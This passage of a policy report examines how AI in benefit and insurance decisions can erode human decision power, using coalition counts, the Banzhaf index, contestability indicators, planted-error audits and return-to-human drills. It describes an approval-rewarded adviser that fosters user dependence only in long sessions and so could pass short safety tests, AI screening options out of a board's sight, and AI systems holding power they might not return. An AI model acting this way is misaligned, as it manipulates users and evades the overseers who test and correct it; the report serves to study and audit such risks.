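These benefits depend on the reviewer differing from the system it checks. A reviewer with the same blind spots might catch 10% of the errors instead of 60%, and the humans would then correct only 800. The institution could also adjust the reviewer until it upheld more refusals. Someone with enough computing power could run 1,000 versions of an appeal through a copy of the reviewer and file whichever did best, which would again favor the rich. And if AI decided nearly all appeals, fewer people would learn to judge them.

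The Fair Work Commission uses AI to do the initial sorting of workplace agreements but rules out generative AI for decisions under its main laws, according to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*. A less strict rule would let AI make a final decision *for* a claimant but not against her. If AI granted the 300 clearest appeals each month in the queue example, human judges could decide the other 1,000 without a backlog. Auditors would have to check samples for wrong approvals, which cost public money. The rule would not work in disputes between a worker and an employer, because any decision for one is against the other.

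Some final decisions seem worth reserving for humans even if AI is more accurate on average:

- decisions against a person that take away her liberty, her children, her home or her right to stay in the country
- the first case on a new question, because it sets a rule for everyone who comes later
- challenges to the rule itself or to the use of the AI system, since an AI reviewer would otherwise help decide whether people could replace it.

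The case for human decisions is weaker when the dispute is about an ordinary fact, such as whether a payslip shows 31,000 or 36,000. A claimant might reasonably prefer an accurate AI answer tomorrow to a less accurate human one in four months. She should still be able to ask for a human judge afterward, and the tribunal needs enough judges that she doesn't have to wait another four months for one.

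## A formal measure of who holds decision-making power

A law that reserves certain decisions for humans ensures that people take part in them, but not that they settle the outcome, because AI systems could outvote them or choose what they vote on. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, propose a way to measure who actually decides. They note that, according to several theories, people who have lost enough of their decision-making role may lack the skills, institutions or political standing to get it back. There is no widely accepted way to tell how close that point is.

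### Counting the coalitions that can decide

The model comes from social choice theory, which studies how groups turn conflicting preferences into a single decision. A coalition is "decisive" if its members settle the outcome whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is "minimal" if it would no longer be decisive after losing any one member.

Suppose five officials hear benefit appeals and decide by majority. Any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, because three can win and two cannot. Four members are decisive too, but not minimal, since one could leave and the other three would still win. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, so the panel has ten minimal decisive coalitions.

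Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Distribution matters because a group may be decisive about some choices but not others. In a hospital, for example, doctors may decide on treatments while managers decide on budgets.

They also identify three ways people can lose power. An institution can remove humans from decisions ("disenfranchisement"), give AI systems a say ("AI enfranchisement"), or let AI systems control which options reach the humans ("AI agenda control"). The table shows how removing people and adding AI systems would affect the appeals panel.

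| Panel | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | All human | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Three humans, after the agency abolishes two seats | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Three humans and two independent AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two humans and three independent AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

No single metric is enough. Abolishing two seats leaves every coalition all human, but a decision then takes only two people instead of three. Giving those two seats to AI systems instead still leaves ten coalitions of three members, but only one is all human. Six have two humans and one AI system, and three have one human and both AI systems.

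Three officials who agree can still win every vote on that panel, but the all-human count has fallen by 90% because it reflects how much people can disagree and still decide without AI. Two of the original five officials could dissent and the other three would win. With two AI seats, the remaining three officials have to be unanimous or get an AI system's support. Replacing a third official is more serious because AI systems can then decide without any human. The all-human count is therefore the better early warning, while the all-AI count shows when people can no longer stop a decision.

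Decision-making power depends on the voting rule as well as on who holds the seats. If the panel with three AI systems needed four votes to decide, every decisive coalition would include at least one human. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in such coalitions in high-stakes fields, including military applications and critical infrastructure. But a four-vote rule also makes existing decisions harder to change, including any mistakes an AI system has made. Two officials who wanted to overturn a wrongful refusal would need two AI systems to agree with them, instead of one under majority rule.

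### Two seats, one model

The table assumes that the AI systems vote independently. Suppose instead that the panel has three humans and two AI seats, and that both AI seats run the same model and always vote together. The panel then has, in effect, four voters. The AI pair has two votes and each human has one, and it still takes three votes to win.

The normalized Banzhaf index measures how much power each voter has. It is named after John Banzhaf, a lawyer who argued in 1965 that some members of a New York county board could never change a result with their votes. To calculate the index, one lists every winning coalition and counts the "swings", which are cases where a coalition would lose if a particular voter left it. A voter's index is her share of all the swings.

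| Winning coalition | How many there are | Who has a swing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI pair and one human | 3 | The pair and that human |
| The AI pair and two humans | 3 | The pair |
| The three humans without the pair | 1 | Each human |
| Everyone | 1 | Nobody |

The pair has 3 + 3 = 6 swings. Each human has 2, one with the pair and one with the other two humans. The total is 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12, so the pair holds half of the voting power and each human holds one sixth. If the AI systems voted independently, each of the five voters would hold one fifth. Voting as a pair therefore reduces the humans' combined share from 60% to 50%, although they still hold three of the five seats.

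If every voter tossed a coin, the chance that a given official's vote would decide the result would now be 25%, down from 37.5% when the AI systems were independent. Counting coalitions could give the wrong impression that the panel has become more human, because one in four minimal decisive coalitions is now all human, compared with one in ten before. The four coalitions are the three humans together and the AI pair with any one human.

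The index treats all coalitions as equally likely, which is a weakness because officials who trained together may vote together more often than this assumption implies. Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes, so a panel that bought its two AI systems from separate suppliers would probably fall between the two cases.

### When one coalition decides everything

If a third seat ran the same model, the model would have three of the five votes and would determine every outcome, however the two remaining officials voted. Their Banzhaf index would be zero, even though they still attended, voted and signed the decisions. The model alone would be the panel's only minimal decisive coalition.

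Moon and Boudreaux identify this structure, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, as the formal end state of the loss of human agency. With three *independent* AI systems, nine of the ten minimal coalitions still included a human. An agency could therefore move its panel to the end state by switching to a single supplier, without giving AI more seats.

A single minimal coalition isn't always a bad sign. A jury that must be unanimous has only one, made up of all its members. An absolute monarch is a coalition of one, with no AI involved. Anyone using the measure therefore has to look at who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are. The words "for all choices" also matter, because a model that decides every benefit appeal has much less power if people still control the agency's budget, the eligibility rules and the contract for the model.

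This also affects whether people could take their power back. A legislature could dissolve the appeals panel even if one model held all five seats. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) explains why doing the same across a whole society might be impossible. AI systems in control would have to choose to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. The coalition model captures only the need for the AI systems' consent. Empirical evidence, rather than a count of votes, is needed to determine whether people would still have the skills and what removal would cost.

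Gafni (2025) gives a theoretical reason to think that concentrated power would last. The paper studies groups that can use their voting rule to replace that rule. A majority can vote to give up majority rule, for example, but only the dictator can vote to end a dictatorship. In one version of the model, where members' preferences are random and unbiased, dictatorship is the only rule that no alternative can displace. This result depends on assumptions about what members expect and how the rule breaks ties. Real dictators also fall to strikes and revolts, which happen outside any voting rule, although AI could make these less effective too.

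### Control over the options

An AI system can have a great deal of power over a decision without having a vote. Suppose a five-person board at a benefits agency decides how to recover overpayments. An AI system screens twenty workable options and shows the board three. Only the humans vote, so all ten minimal decisive coalitions are made up of humans, and each member has a fifth of the voting power. But even a unanimous board cannot choose any of the seventeen options that the AI system screened out.

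Suppose all five members would rank the twenty options in the same order. The system could get them to choose their tenth favorite by showing it with two options they like less. It could do this with any option except their bottom two, so the board's own judgment rules out only those two. This could happen even if the system had no aims. If it screened out options that took a lot of staff time, the board might never learn that it could have written off small debts, and the minutes would record a unanimous human decision.

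In the RAND interview, Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people do not know about the options the AI has excluded. A count of decisive coalitions can detect agenda control only if it covers all twenty options. It would then show that no group of humans is decisive for seventeen of them. Somebody therefore has to keep the full list, which is difficult if an AI system also generated it, since the system may have discarded other options before writing anything down.

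The agency could test the screening by adding two of the excluded options, chosen at random, to each shortlist. If the board picked one of them at 30% of its meetings, the screening would clearly be changing its decisions. If the board almost never picked one, the shortlists would probably be reasonable. Members would have to read five proposals instead of three. Human staff also decide what reaches a board, so the test would be worth running on them too.

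### What a person could secure alone

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI system that can only give a person advice, which she is always free to ignore. Oberman's index is what she could have attained without the adviser minus what she can secure with it, both measured by the goals she had at the start.

Suppose a woman in a long dispute with her landlord could have secured 100 by herself. The index has three parts:

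- The adviser has already steered her into a position from which she could secure only 90 alone, so she has lost 10.
- She now follows some of its advice without checking. If it turned against her, she could be sure of only 70, so she has lost another 20.
- The adviser is in fact helpful, and she can expect 95. This is 25 better than the worst case, so the index gives a credit of 25.

Her index is 10 + 20 − 25 = 5, which equals 100 − 95. With a better adviser, she might expect 105. Her index would then be −5, and she would count as having gained.

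She could still be sure of only 70 if that adviser turned against her. Oberman uses Pettit's idea of non-domination to justify measuring power by the worst case, but in the final figure good treatment can cancel out the loss. A republican would object that this gives a master credit for being kind. They should look at the fall from 90 to 70 separately. Someone who thinks only the probability of interference matters would want to know how likely the adviser is to turn against her, which the index does not include.

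People may rely on an adviser more the longer they use it, so a single measurement at the start is not enough. In one of Oberman's examples, an adviser rewarded for user approval can encourage dependence. This lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.01 in every later round, with each gain discounted by 5% per round of delay. The discounted gains total about 0.097 over a 15-round session, which is less than the initial loss, but about 0.102 over 16 rounds, which is more. The adviser therefore benefits from encouraging dependence only if the session lasts at least 16 rounds. Such an adviser could pass a safety test that used short conversations and still encourage dependence in longer ones.

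Unlike a coalition count, the index can detect the influence of an adviser that has no vote. But someone has to estimate what a person could have achieved without the adviser, which is hard outside a simple model. Oberman also assumes that the person's unaided skills don't decline. If a tenant has forgotten how to deal with the landlord herself, the index overstates how well she could do without the adviser.

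The index also covers only one person at a time, and a small influence on each person can add up to a large influence on a group. Suppose each member of a voting body would otherwise vote at random, but a shared adviser raises the chance that each votes for its preferred option from 50% to 60%. That option would win 68% of the time on a five-member panel and about 98% of the time in an assembly of 101 members. People with firm views would be harder to sway, but the adviser could still largely determine the outcome of close votes with only a modest effect on each member.

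### Influence that people do not notice

Experts can be much easier to influence than in that illustration. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical work of separating causes from coincidences. Each worked with an AI agent to analyze a dataset, making four decisions about how to analyze it and recommending whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The four decisions and the recommendation each had two reasonable answers, and the researchers flipped a coin to decide which answer the agent would favor. The agent made the best honest case for that answer, and the participants did not know it had been chosen by coin flip.

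On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, which may have been due to chance. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The experts may well have made the final decision themselves, but they based it on an analysis that the coin flips had largely determined.

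More than half of the experts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points and only 15% mentioned the agent. A coalition count would record 50 human decisions, and interviewing the experts would have done little to correct it. They did not necessarily do anything wrong, since both options were defensible and it is often sensible to accept a competent colleague's view on a close question. But one model could advise thousands of experts and tip all of their close questions the same way.

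AI could also change what people want. The coalition metrics measure whether people can get what they vote for, wherever their preferences came from. If years of conversations with an AI system convinced the board members that appeals were a waste of money, they would keep their full voting power and use it to abolish appeals. Oberman leaves such changes to future work.

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models to measure how often AI undermines users' judgment about their beliefs, values or actions. It reports that the potential for this appears to be increasing. Studies like this can reveal influence that counting votes would miss. Identifying when that influence is manipulation is much harder, because people also change their minds for good reasons, including after talking to an AI system.

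### People outside the panel

A claimant has no seat on the appeals panel, so the coalition metrics leave her out. Suppose one agency has a panel of five humans and allows no further appeal. Another has a panel of five AI systems, but any claimant can take the panel's decision to an independent human tribunal with the time and authority to overturn it. Judged by their panels, the first agency gets a perfect score and the second gets the worst possible one, even though only the second lets claimants contest a panel's decision. The Stimson Center argues that AI-mediated decisions should both remain under identifiable human authority and be transparent enough to contest. Coalition counts measure something close to human authority, but they do not measure contestability.

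Including the tribunal in the count would help. If it had three judges who decided by majority, any two of them would be decisive for every refusal that reached them. But the count would also have to allow for wronged people who never appeal.

Contestability differs from voting power because a claimant should lose if her case is bad, while a decisive coalition wins regardless of the quality of its case. Pettit compares the claimant to an editor rather than an author. She could have no swings and still be well protected, as long as the judges respond to good arguments and can act on them.

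The people who shaped the AI systems do not have seats either, but if a developer can change how its model votes, the power that the Banzhaf index assigns to the AI pair belongs partly to the developer. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses social choice theory to design ways for people to control AI collectively. It models a deployed AI system as a rule for combining people's preferences, and points out that collective decisions arise throughout the system's development. Someone assessing the appeals panel this way would ask whose preferences went into the model's votes, and whether they included claimants' preferences. The assessor could also list the companies and officials able to change the model next to each AI seat. The list might show that a panel with three AI seats depends on one supplier, which a claimant could at least try to take to court.

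## Practical signs that the power to challenge is shrinking

Suppose a benefits agency refuses 50,000 claims a year and receives only 500 appeals. Claimants might be satisfied, or the agency might be deciding carefully because it expects appeals. It might also be making thousands of mistakes that go unchallenged because the people affected expect to lose or don't know they can appeal. Counting decisive coalitions would not distinguish between these explanations, because claimants are not members of any panel.

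*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an objection process by the number of cases alone, since people may stay silent because they don't know the procedure or fear that using it will count against them.

### Why few people appeal

Three further kinds of data help to separate the possible explanations.

| Why few people appeal | Independent audit of refusals | Survey of people refused | Recheck of lost appeals |
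|---|---|---|---|
| The agency rarely gives them cause | Few errors | Most know how to appeal and expect a fair hearing | Few errors |
| The agency is careful because it expects appeals | Few errors | Most know how to appeal and expect a fair hearing | Few errors |
| Victims have given up | Many errors | Many don't know how to appeal or expect to lose | Often many errors |

The first two rows are identical, so they don't show whether claimants' control is virtual or inhibitory. The difference becomes visible only when appealing gets harder. If one region closed its tribunal office and errors then rose there but not elsewhere, the threat of appeals had probably been keeping the agency careful. The distinction matters when a government wants to save money by abolishing an appeals body that hears few cases.

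Audits can be small. The US health department estimated that 13% of Medicare Advantage refusals were wrong after experts read 250 refusals to authorize treatment, according to the American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022). If the sample had been a simple random one, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. The experts also identified the causes of the errors, including insurers' use of clinical criteria that are not in Medicare's rules.

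Surveys can show why people do not challenge decisions. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports on a 2025 survey of privately insured working-age adults. Only about half of those who had been denied coverage appealed. Many of the others thought an appeal would make no difference, doubted they had the right to one, or did not know whom to contact.

Half is still far more than the under 1% in the insurance marketplaces' own records. The survey covered a wider group of people, but the gap is probably mainly because respondents were reporting denials they remembered, of care a doctor had recommended. The records include every denied claim, even those denied for billing problems that a patient may never notice. An institution could cite the higher figure to look open to challenge, or the lower one to look as if nobody had any complaints.

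Appeal outcomes are harder to interpret than they look. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports the inspector general's figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The last column is the share of denials that patients appealed multiplied by the share of appeals they won.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Share of all denials reversed |
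|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Skilled nursing has a very different appeal win rate from the other two, but insurers reversed a similar share of all denials in all three. HHS OIG's report on skilled nursing, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), concludes that insurers initially refused some patients necessary care, and raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. Appeals corrected only about 18% of the errors if those denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, but all or nearly all of the errors if those denials were right. Only an audit of the unappealed denials could narrow that range.

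The 95% figure may overstate how often insurers were wrong. A plan's public star rating suffers when the outside reviewer reverses a denial the insurer has upheld. KFF suggests that insurers that expect few appeals may prefer to give in early.

Differences in appeal rates between institutions are also hard to interpret. In 2024, patients appealed 1.6% of denials by the insurer Kaiser and 19.9% of denials by CVS, according to KFF. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle disagreements before anyone files an appeal. They may also be less willing to challenge their own organization. Kaiser's patients won 51% of their appeals, the lowest rate among the large insurers, which fits either explanation.

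### What existing measures capture

Most proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment measure how much AI does. Kulveit and colleagues suggest economic, cultural and political metrics, including AI's share of economic output, counted separately from labor and capital, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces them, and how to recognize a tipping point. A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society, along with related news.

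*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many of these proposals do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. Programmers who have AI write all their code have not necessarily lost anything important. Similarly, AI use would rise whether 100,000 claimants had it draft their appeals or an agency had it refuse 100,000 claims. *Who's in Charge?* makes the related point that an individual's deferring to an AI system is not in itself a sign of disempowerment.

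Adoption figures are still useful despite this objection, because they help show where to look. The post suggests combining them with interviews of people who use AI in a particular job, and asking whether they can predict what the system will do. A caseworker who can predict which claims the system will refuse is better able to question it than one who finds out when the claimant does.

Moon and Boudreaux come closer to measuring people's power, because their coalition counts track who can settle a decision. They recommend following those counts over many years and benchmarking whether an organization could restore human decision-making. Boudreaux told RAND that the two are developing "agency audits" to assess what each new model might do to human decision-making. Each institution would also need its own audit, because the same model might help a claimant's lawyer in one office and screen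 out a board's options in another.

Other frameworks are about who controls AI. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, presented by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at a 2025 conference on AI ethics, proposes an index of the power that academia, civil society, the technology sector and government hold over one another. For each pair, the index would cover one party's resources, how it can use them, which of the other's actions it can influence and by how much, and what each side gives up in the process. The researchers do not want to equalize power, because they think governments should have more power than companies to pass regulations.

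The paper describes the index as a concept and provides no data. It recommends that experts choose the indicators over several anonymous rounds, so that prominent participants don't sway the rest. One part of the index covers what the weaker side would lose by refusing. This is close to what people would lose by leaving an institution, which makes that part useful for contestability. But "civil society" includes both large campaign groups and individual claimants, so the score for civil society could rise while claimants' position got worse.

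Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, grade how much of a decision an organization has handed to a democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly:

- Level 0: the organization's leaders decide alone.
- Level 1: the process advises them.
- Level 2: its decision takes effect unless the leaders amend or veto it under rules set in advance.
- Level 3: its decision is binding.
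- Level 4: binding processes also start automatically when a specified condition arises.
- Level 5: the democratic system also decides when and how to use such processes.

They assess the quality of the process separately, including whether its participants are representative and well informed, because binding an organization to a badly made decision can be risky. The levels measure what Pettit calls authorial control. An agency could reach level 3 by letting an assembly write binding eligibility rules, and still give no appeal to a claimant whose file it had misread.

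### Seven indicators

The indicators below are meant to show whether a person with a good case can get a decision changed at a single institution, which none of the earlier measures shows directly. Any one indicator could mislead by itself, and an institution under pressure could manipulate all of them.

| Indicator | Data source | Warning sign | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors corrected | Independent audit of random decisions, plus appeal records | It falls, or stays very low | Narrow the definition of an error |
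| Override rate | Decision logs, compared with the AI system's audited error rate | Reviewers override far less often than the system errs | Tell staff to override some trivial cases |
| Time to remedy | Dates of the decision and of the actual repayment or reinstatement | The slowest tenth of cases get slower | Stop the clock at the ruling, not the payment |
| Wins that change the system | Follow-up of successful challenges | People keep winning on the same point | Concede strong cases before a ruling; count changes of wording |
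| Cost of leaving | Surveys of people who left or tried to | Leavers lose more income or wait longer | Count moves to a competitor that uses the same model |
| Challengers' independence | Accounts, contracts and appointments | More of their money comes from the institution | Pay them through a third party |
| Success in returning work to humans | Unannounced drills | Staff are slower or less accurate than last time | Rehearse, or use only the best staff |

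Boudreaux lists the rate at which people override AI recommendations as a trend to watch. This rate means little without the AI system's error rate. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers override 0.1%, they catch at most one error in twenty. With a system that is wrong in only 0.2% of cases, the same override rate could mean they catch half. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that write and test software, holds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing it. It also recommends having reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the machine's, which would show how often they disagreed with it and then gave way. A high override rate does not prove good oversight either, because reviewers may be overturning correct decisions.

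Average response times can hide the people who wait longest. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a median response time of about a day for standard requests. Among the Commonwealth Fund's respondents who challenged a refusal to authorize care and received an answer, nearly 80% waited two weeks or more for it. Both figures can be true because most requests never lead to a dispute.

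The fourth indicator covers successful challenges that produce no correction, a failure that *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists among the ways contestation breaks down. Robodebt had a version of this problem, since individual claimants won while the calculation stayed the same. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends public reports on how challenges change outcomes and rules over time. To be useful, these reports would need to group successful challenges by cause, so that readers could see whether last year's most common mistake was still common.

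Reports should include counts as well as percentages. Under new US rules, insurers in several public programs had to publish figures on prior authorization requests for the first time by March 2026, but only as percentages. KFF points out that an insurer reporting that 0% of appeals succeeded does not have to disclose whether it rejected them all or received none. Percentages can also make an improvement look like a decline. Some insurers exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve, which spares patients a delay but lowers the insurer's approval rate, because the remaining requests are more doubtful.

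### Planting errors

An outside auditor could measure the first indicator directly by deliberately creating errors. Suppose 200 people who receive a benefit agree to let the auditor enter a wrong decision on their file at some point in the year. The agency's staff do not know which files these are, and the auditor repays any losses after three months. Some volunteers overlook the letter, some decide not to appeal, and some appeal and lose. The agency corrects 30 of the 200 decisions, or 15%. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 10% and 20%.

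Unlike typical claimants, the volunteers know that a mistake may be coming, which makes them more alert, and that they will get their money back, which gives them less reason to challenge it. Neither difference matters much for measuring a trend, provided the auditor recruits and briefs people the same way each time.

Detecting a decline takes many more files. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 15% to 10%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor would need about 680 files in each round. With 200 files a round, it would miss such a fall about two times in three. Detecting a fall to 5% would take only about 140 files. A small agency could reach 680 by combining four quarterly rounds of 170 into an annual figure. Alternatively, trained testers could challenge every planted error. This would require fewer volunteers to find out whether reviewers correct obvious mistakes,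 but it wouldn't show who gives up.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with tests of whether overseers detect and override bad outputs. According to the paper, future compliance testing will probably fall somewhere between the two. Checklists are easy to complete, but an agency can truthfully confirm that reviewers are able to override the system even if none of them ever has. Tests of overseers are better, but they require people with experience in designing studies, whom many agencies lack.

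A national audit office or an ombudsman could build up expertise in testing agencies with false decisions and use it on many of them. Independence is a stronger reason to give it the job, because an agency that ran its own tests could warn its staff, and a supplier could tune its system to the test files. The auditor would need legal authority to enter false decisions, a budget that the agency does not control, and a duty to publish the results. Groups that represent claimants should help choose the errors, because they know which ones people encounter.

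A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that tests that use planted errors concentrate on failures that are expected and easy to simulate. They can miss institutional reasons for failure, such as managers who recognize a problem but fear that fixing it would admit liability. Auditors could partly allow for this by following each case until the money arrives, instead of stopping when a reviewer spots the mistake.

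### Drills for taking decisions back

An agency with a contractual right to switch off its AI system still has little ability to reverse course if nobody there remembers how to decide a claim. Moon and Boudreaux advise organizations to maintain the expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation they would need to do so.

A drill could start on paper, with staff deciding copies of 400 recent files once a year without seeing the AI system's output. The system's decisions would still take effect, so claimants wouldn't be harmed if staff were out of practice. Outside experts would establish the right answers. A fall from 96% correct last year to 91% this year would be too large to blame on chance.

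Other problems appear only in a live drill. The agency might discover that it can read the case files only through the supplier's software, or that nobody is sure who has authority to switch the system off. It could limit the drill's risk by taking back one office's claims from the system for a week and letting claimants keep whichever decision was better for them.

The agency also needs enough people who can still decide claims. Suppose its AI system handles 10,000 claims a week and refuses 2,000, and 40 staff can still decide eight claims a day each. In a five-day week they could decide 1,600 claims, which is 16% of the total but 80% of the refusals. With ten more people, the agency could return every refusal to a human and leave the approvals automated. This is a much more realistic goal than being able to decide every claim by hand, and it protects the people who have most reason to complain.

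Drills need to start early. If expertise in welfare law has a critical threshold anything like the one in MIT's summary of the knowledge-collapse model by Acemoglu and colleagues, an agency that waits until something goes wrong to hold its first drill may have nobody left to train the others.

### When a bad result should trigger action

Moon and Boudreaux think minimum levels of human participation should depend on what legitimacy and reversibility require in each field. This principle doesn't set specific numbers. Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary at first, but it is better to set one before the results come in, when nobody knows who will fail to meet it.

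Comparing each year only with the last would miss a gradual loss. If the share of errors corrected fell by one percentage point a year, from 15% to 10%, an auditor would need more than 19,000 files in each round to detect the first year's fall reliably. Auditors should therefore compare each result with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous year. There should also be a minimum correction rate, because an agency that has always corrected only 4% of its errors would otherwise pass every time.

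False alarms are a problem too. If each of the seven indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they vary independently, at least one will go off in about 30% of rounds even when nothing has changed. A single bad result should lead to a closer look, and serious consequences should wait for a second. With the 15% baseline from the illustration, the rules might be:

- If the share of errors corrected falls detectably below the baseline, the auditor investigates and publishes its findings within 60 days.
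- If the share is below 10% in two successive rounds, the agency may not automate any new kind of decision.
- If it is below 5% in two successive rounds, or the agency fails two drills in a row, people must confirm every refusal before it takes effect. Automatic approvals can continue.

The last rule would not be a credible threat if the agency had too few competent staff to carry it out, and ministers would probably waive it to prevent a huge backlog. An agency should therefore have to pass a drill before it automates refusals, and the limit on new automation should apply while it still has the staff to reverse course. Requiring people to confirm refusals achieves little if they approve everything, so the auditor would have to keep planting errors in their queue.

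### When AI does the measuring

Checking thousands of decisions is expensive, and auditors will be tempted to have AI do it. This could make audits much larger and more frequent, but the auditor first has to know how often the AI checker is wrong.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a way to test whether an AI system's routine checks miss errors, developed for AI judgment in science. People establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy, and introduce one known error into another copy. The AI system then examines the material twice, once with neutral instructions and once when explicitly asked to audit it. If it finds far more errors when told to look for them, a routine check will have missed many. The protocol's test case came from organic chemistry, and the paper says that using it in patient care would require validation with clinical cases. Using it for benefit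 decisions would presumably require validation with benefit cases.

Suppose an AI checker reads a large random sample of refusals and flags 8% as wrong. In a calibration test, it caught 60 of 100 planted errors and wrongly flagged 3 of 100 correct refusals. The true error rate is therefore (8 − 3) ÷ (60 − 3), or about 9%. If it had caught only 30 of the planted errors, perhaps because it shared blind spots with the system that made the decisions, the same 8% would imply an error rate of (8 − 3) ÷ (30 − 3), or nearly 19%. Without the calibration test, the auditor could not tell these situations apart and might report 8% in both.

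The calibration has to be repeated whenever the checker or the agency's system changes. The checker should come from a different developer than the system it examines. The planted errors should include some that claimants themselves have found, since AI systems may be good at noticing errors that an AI system invented. People have to establish the right answers without help from either system. If the experts can no longer do so, or can settle their disagreements only by asking an AI system, the auditor should count the drill as failed.
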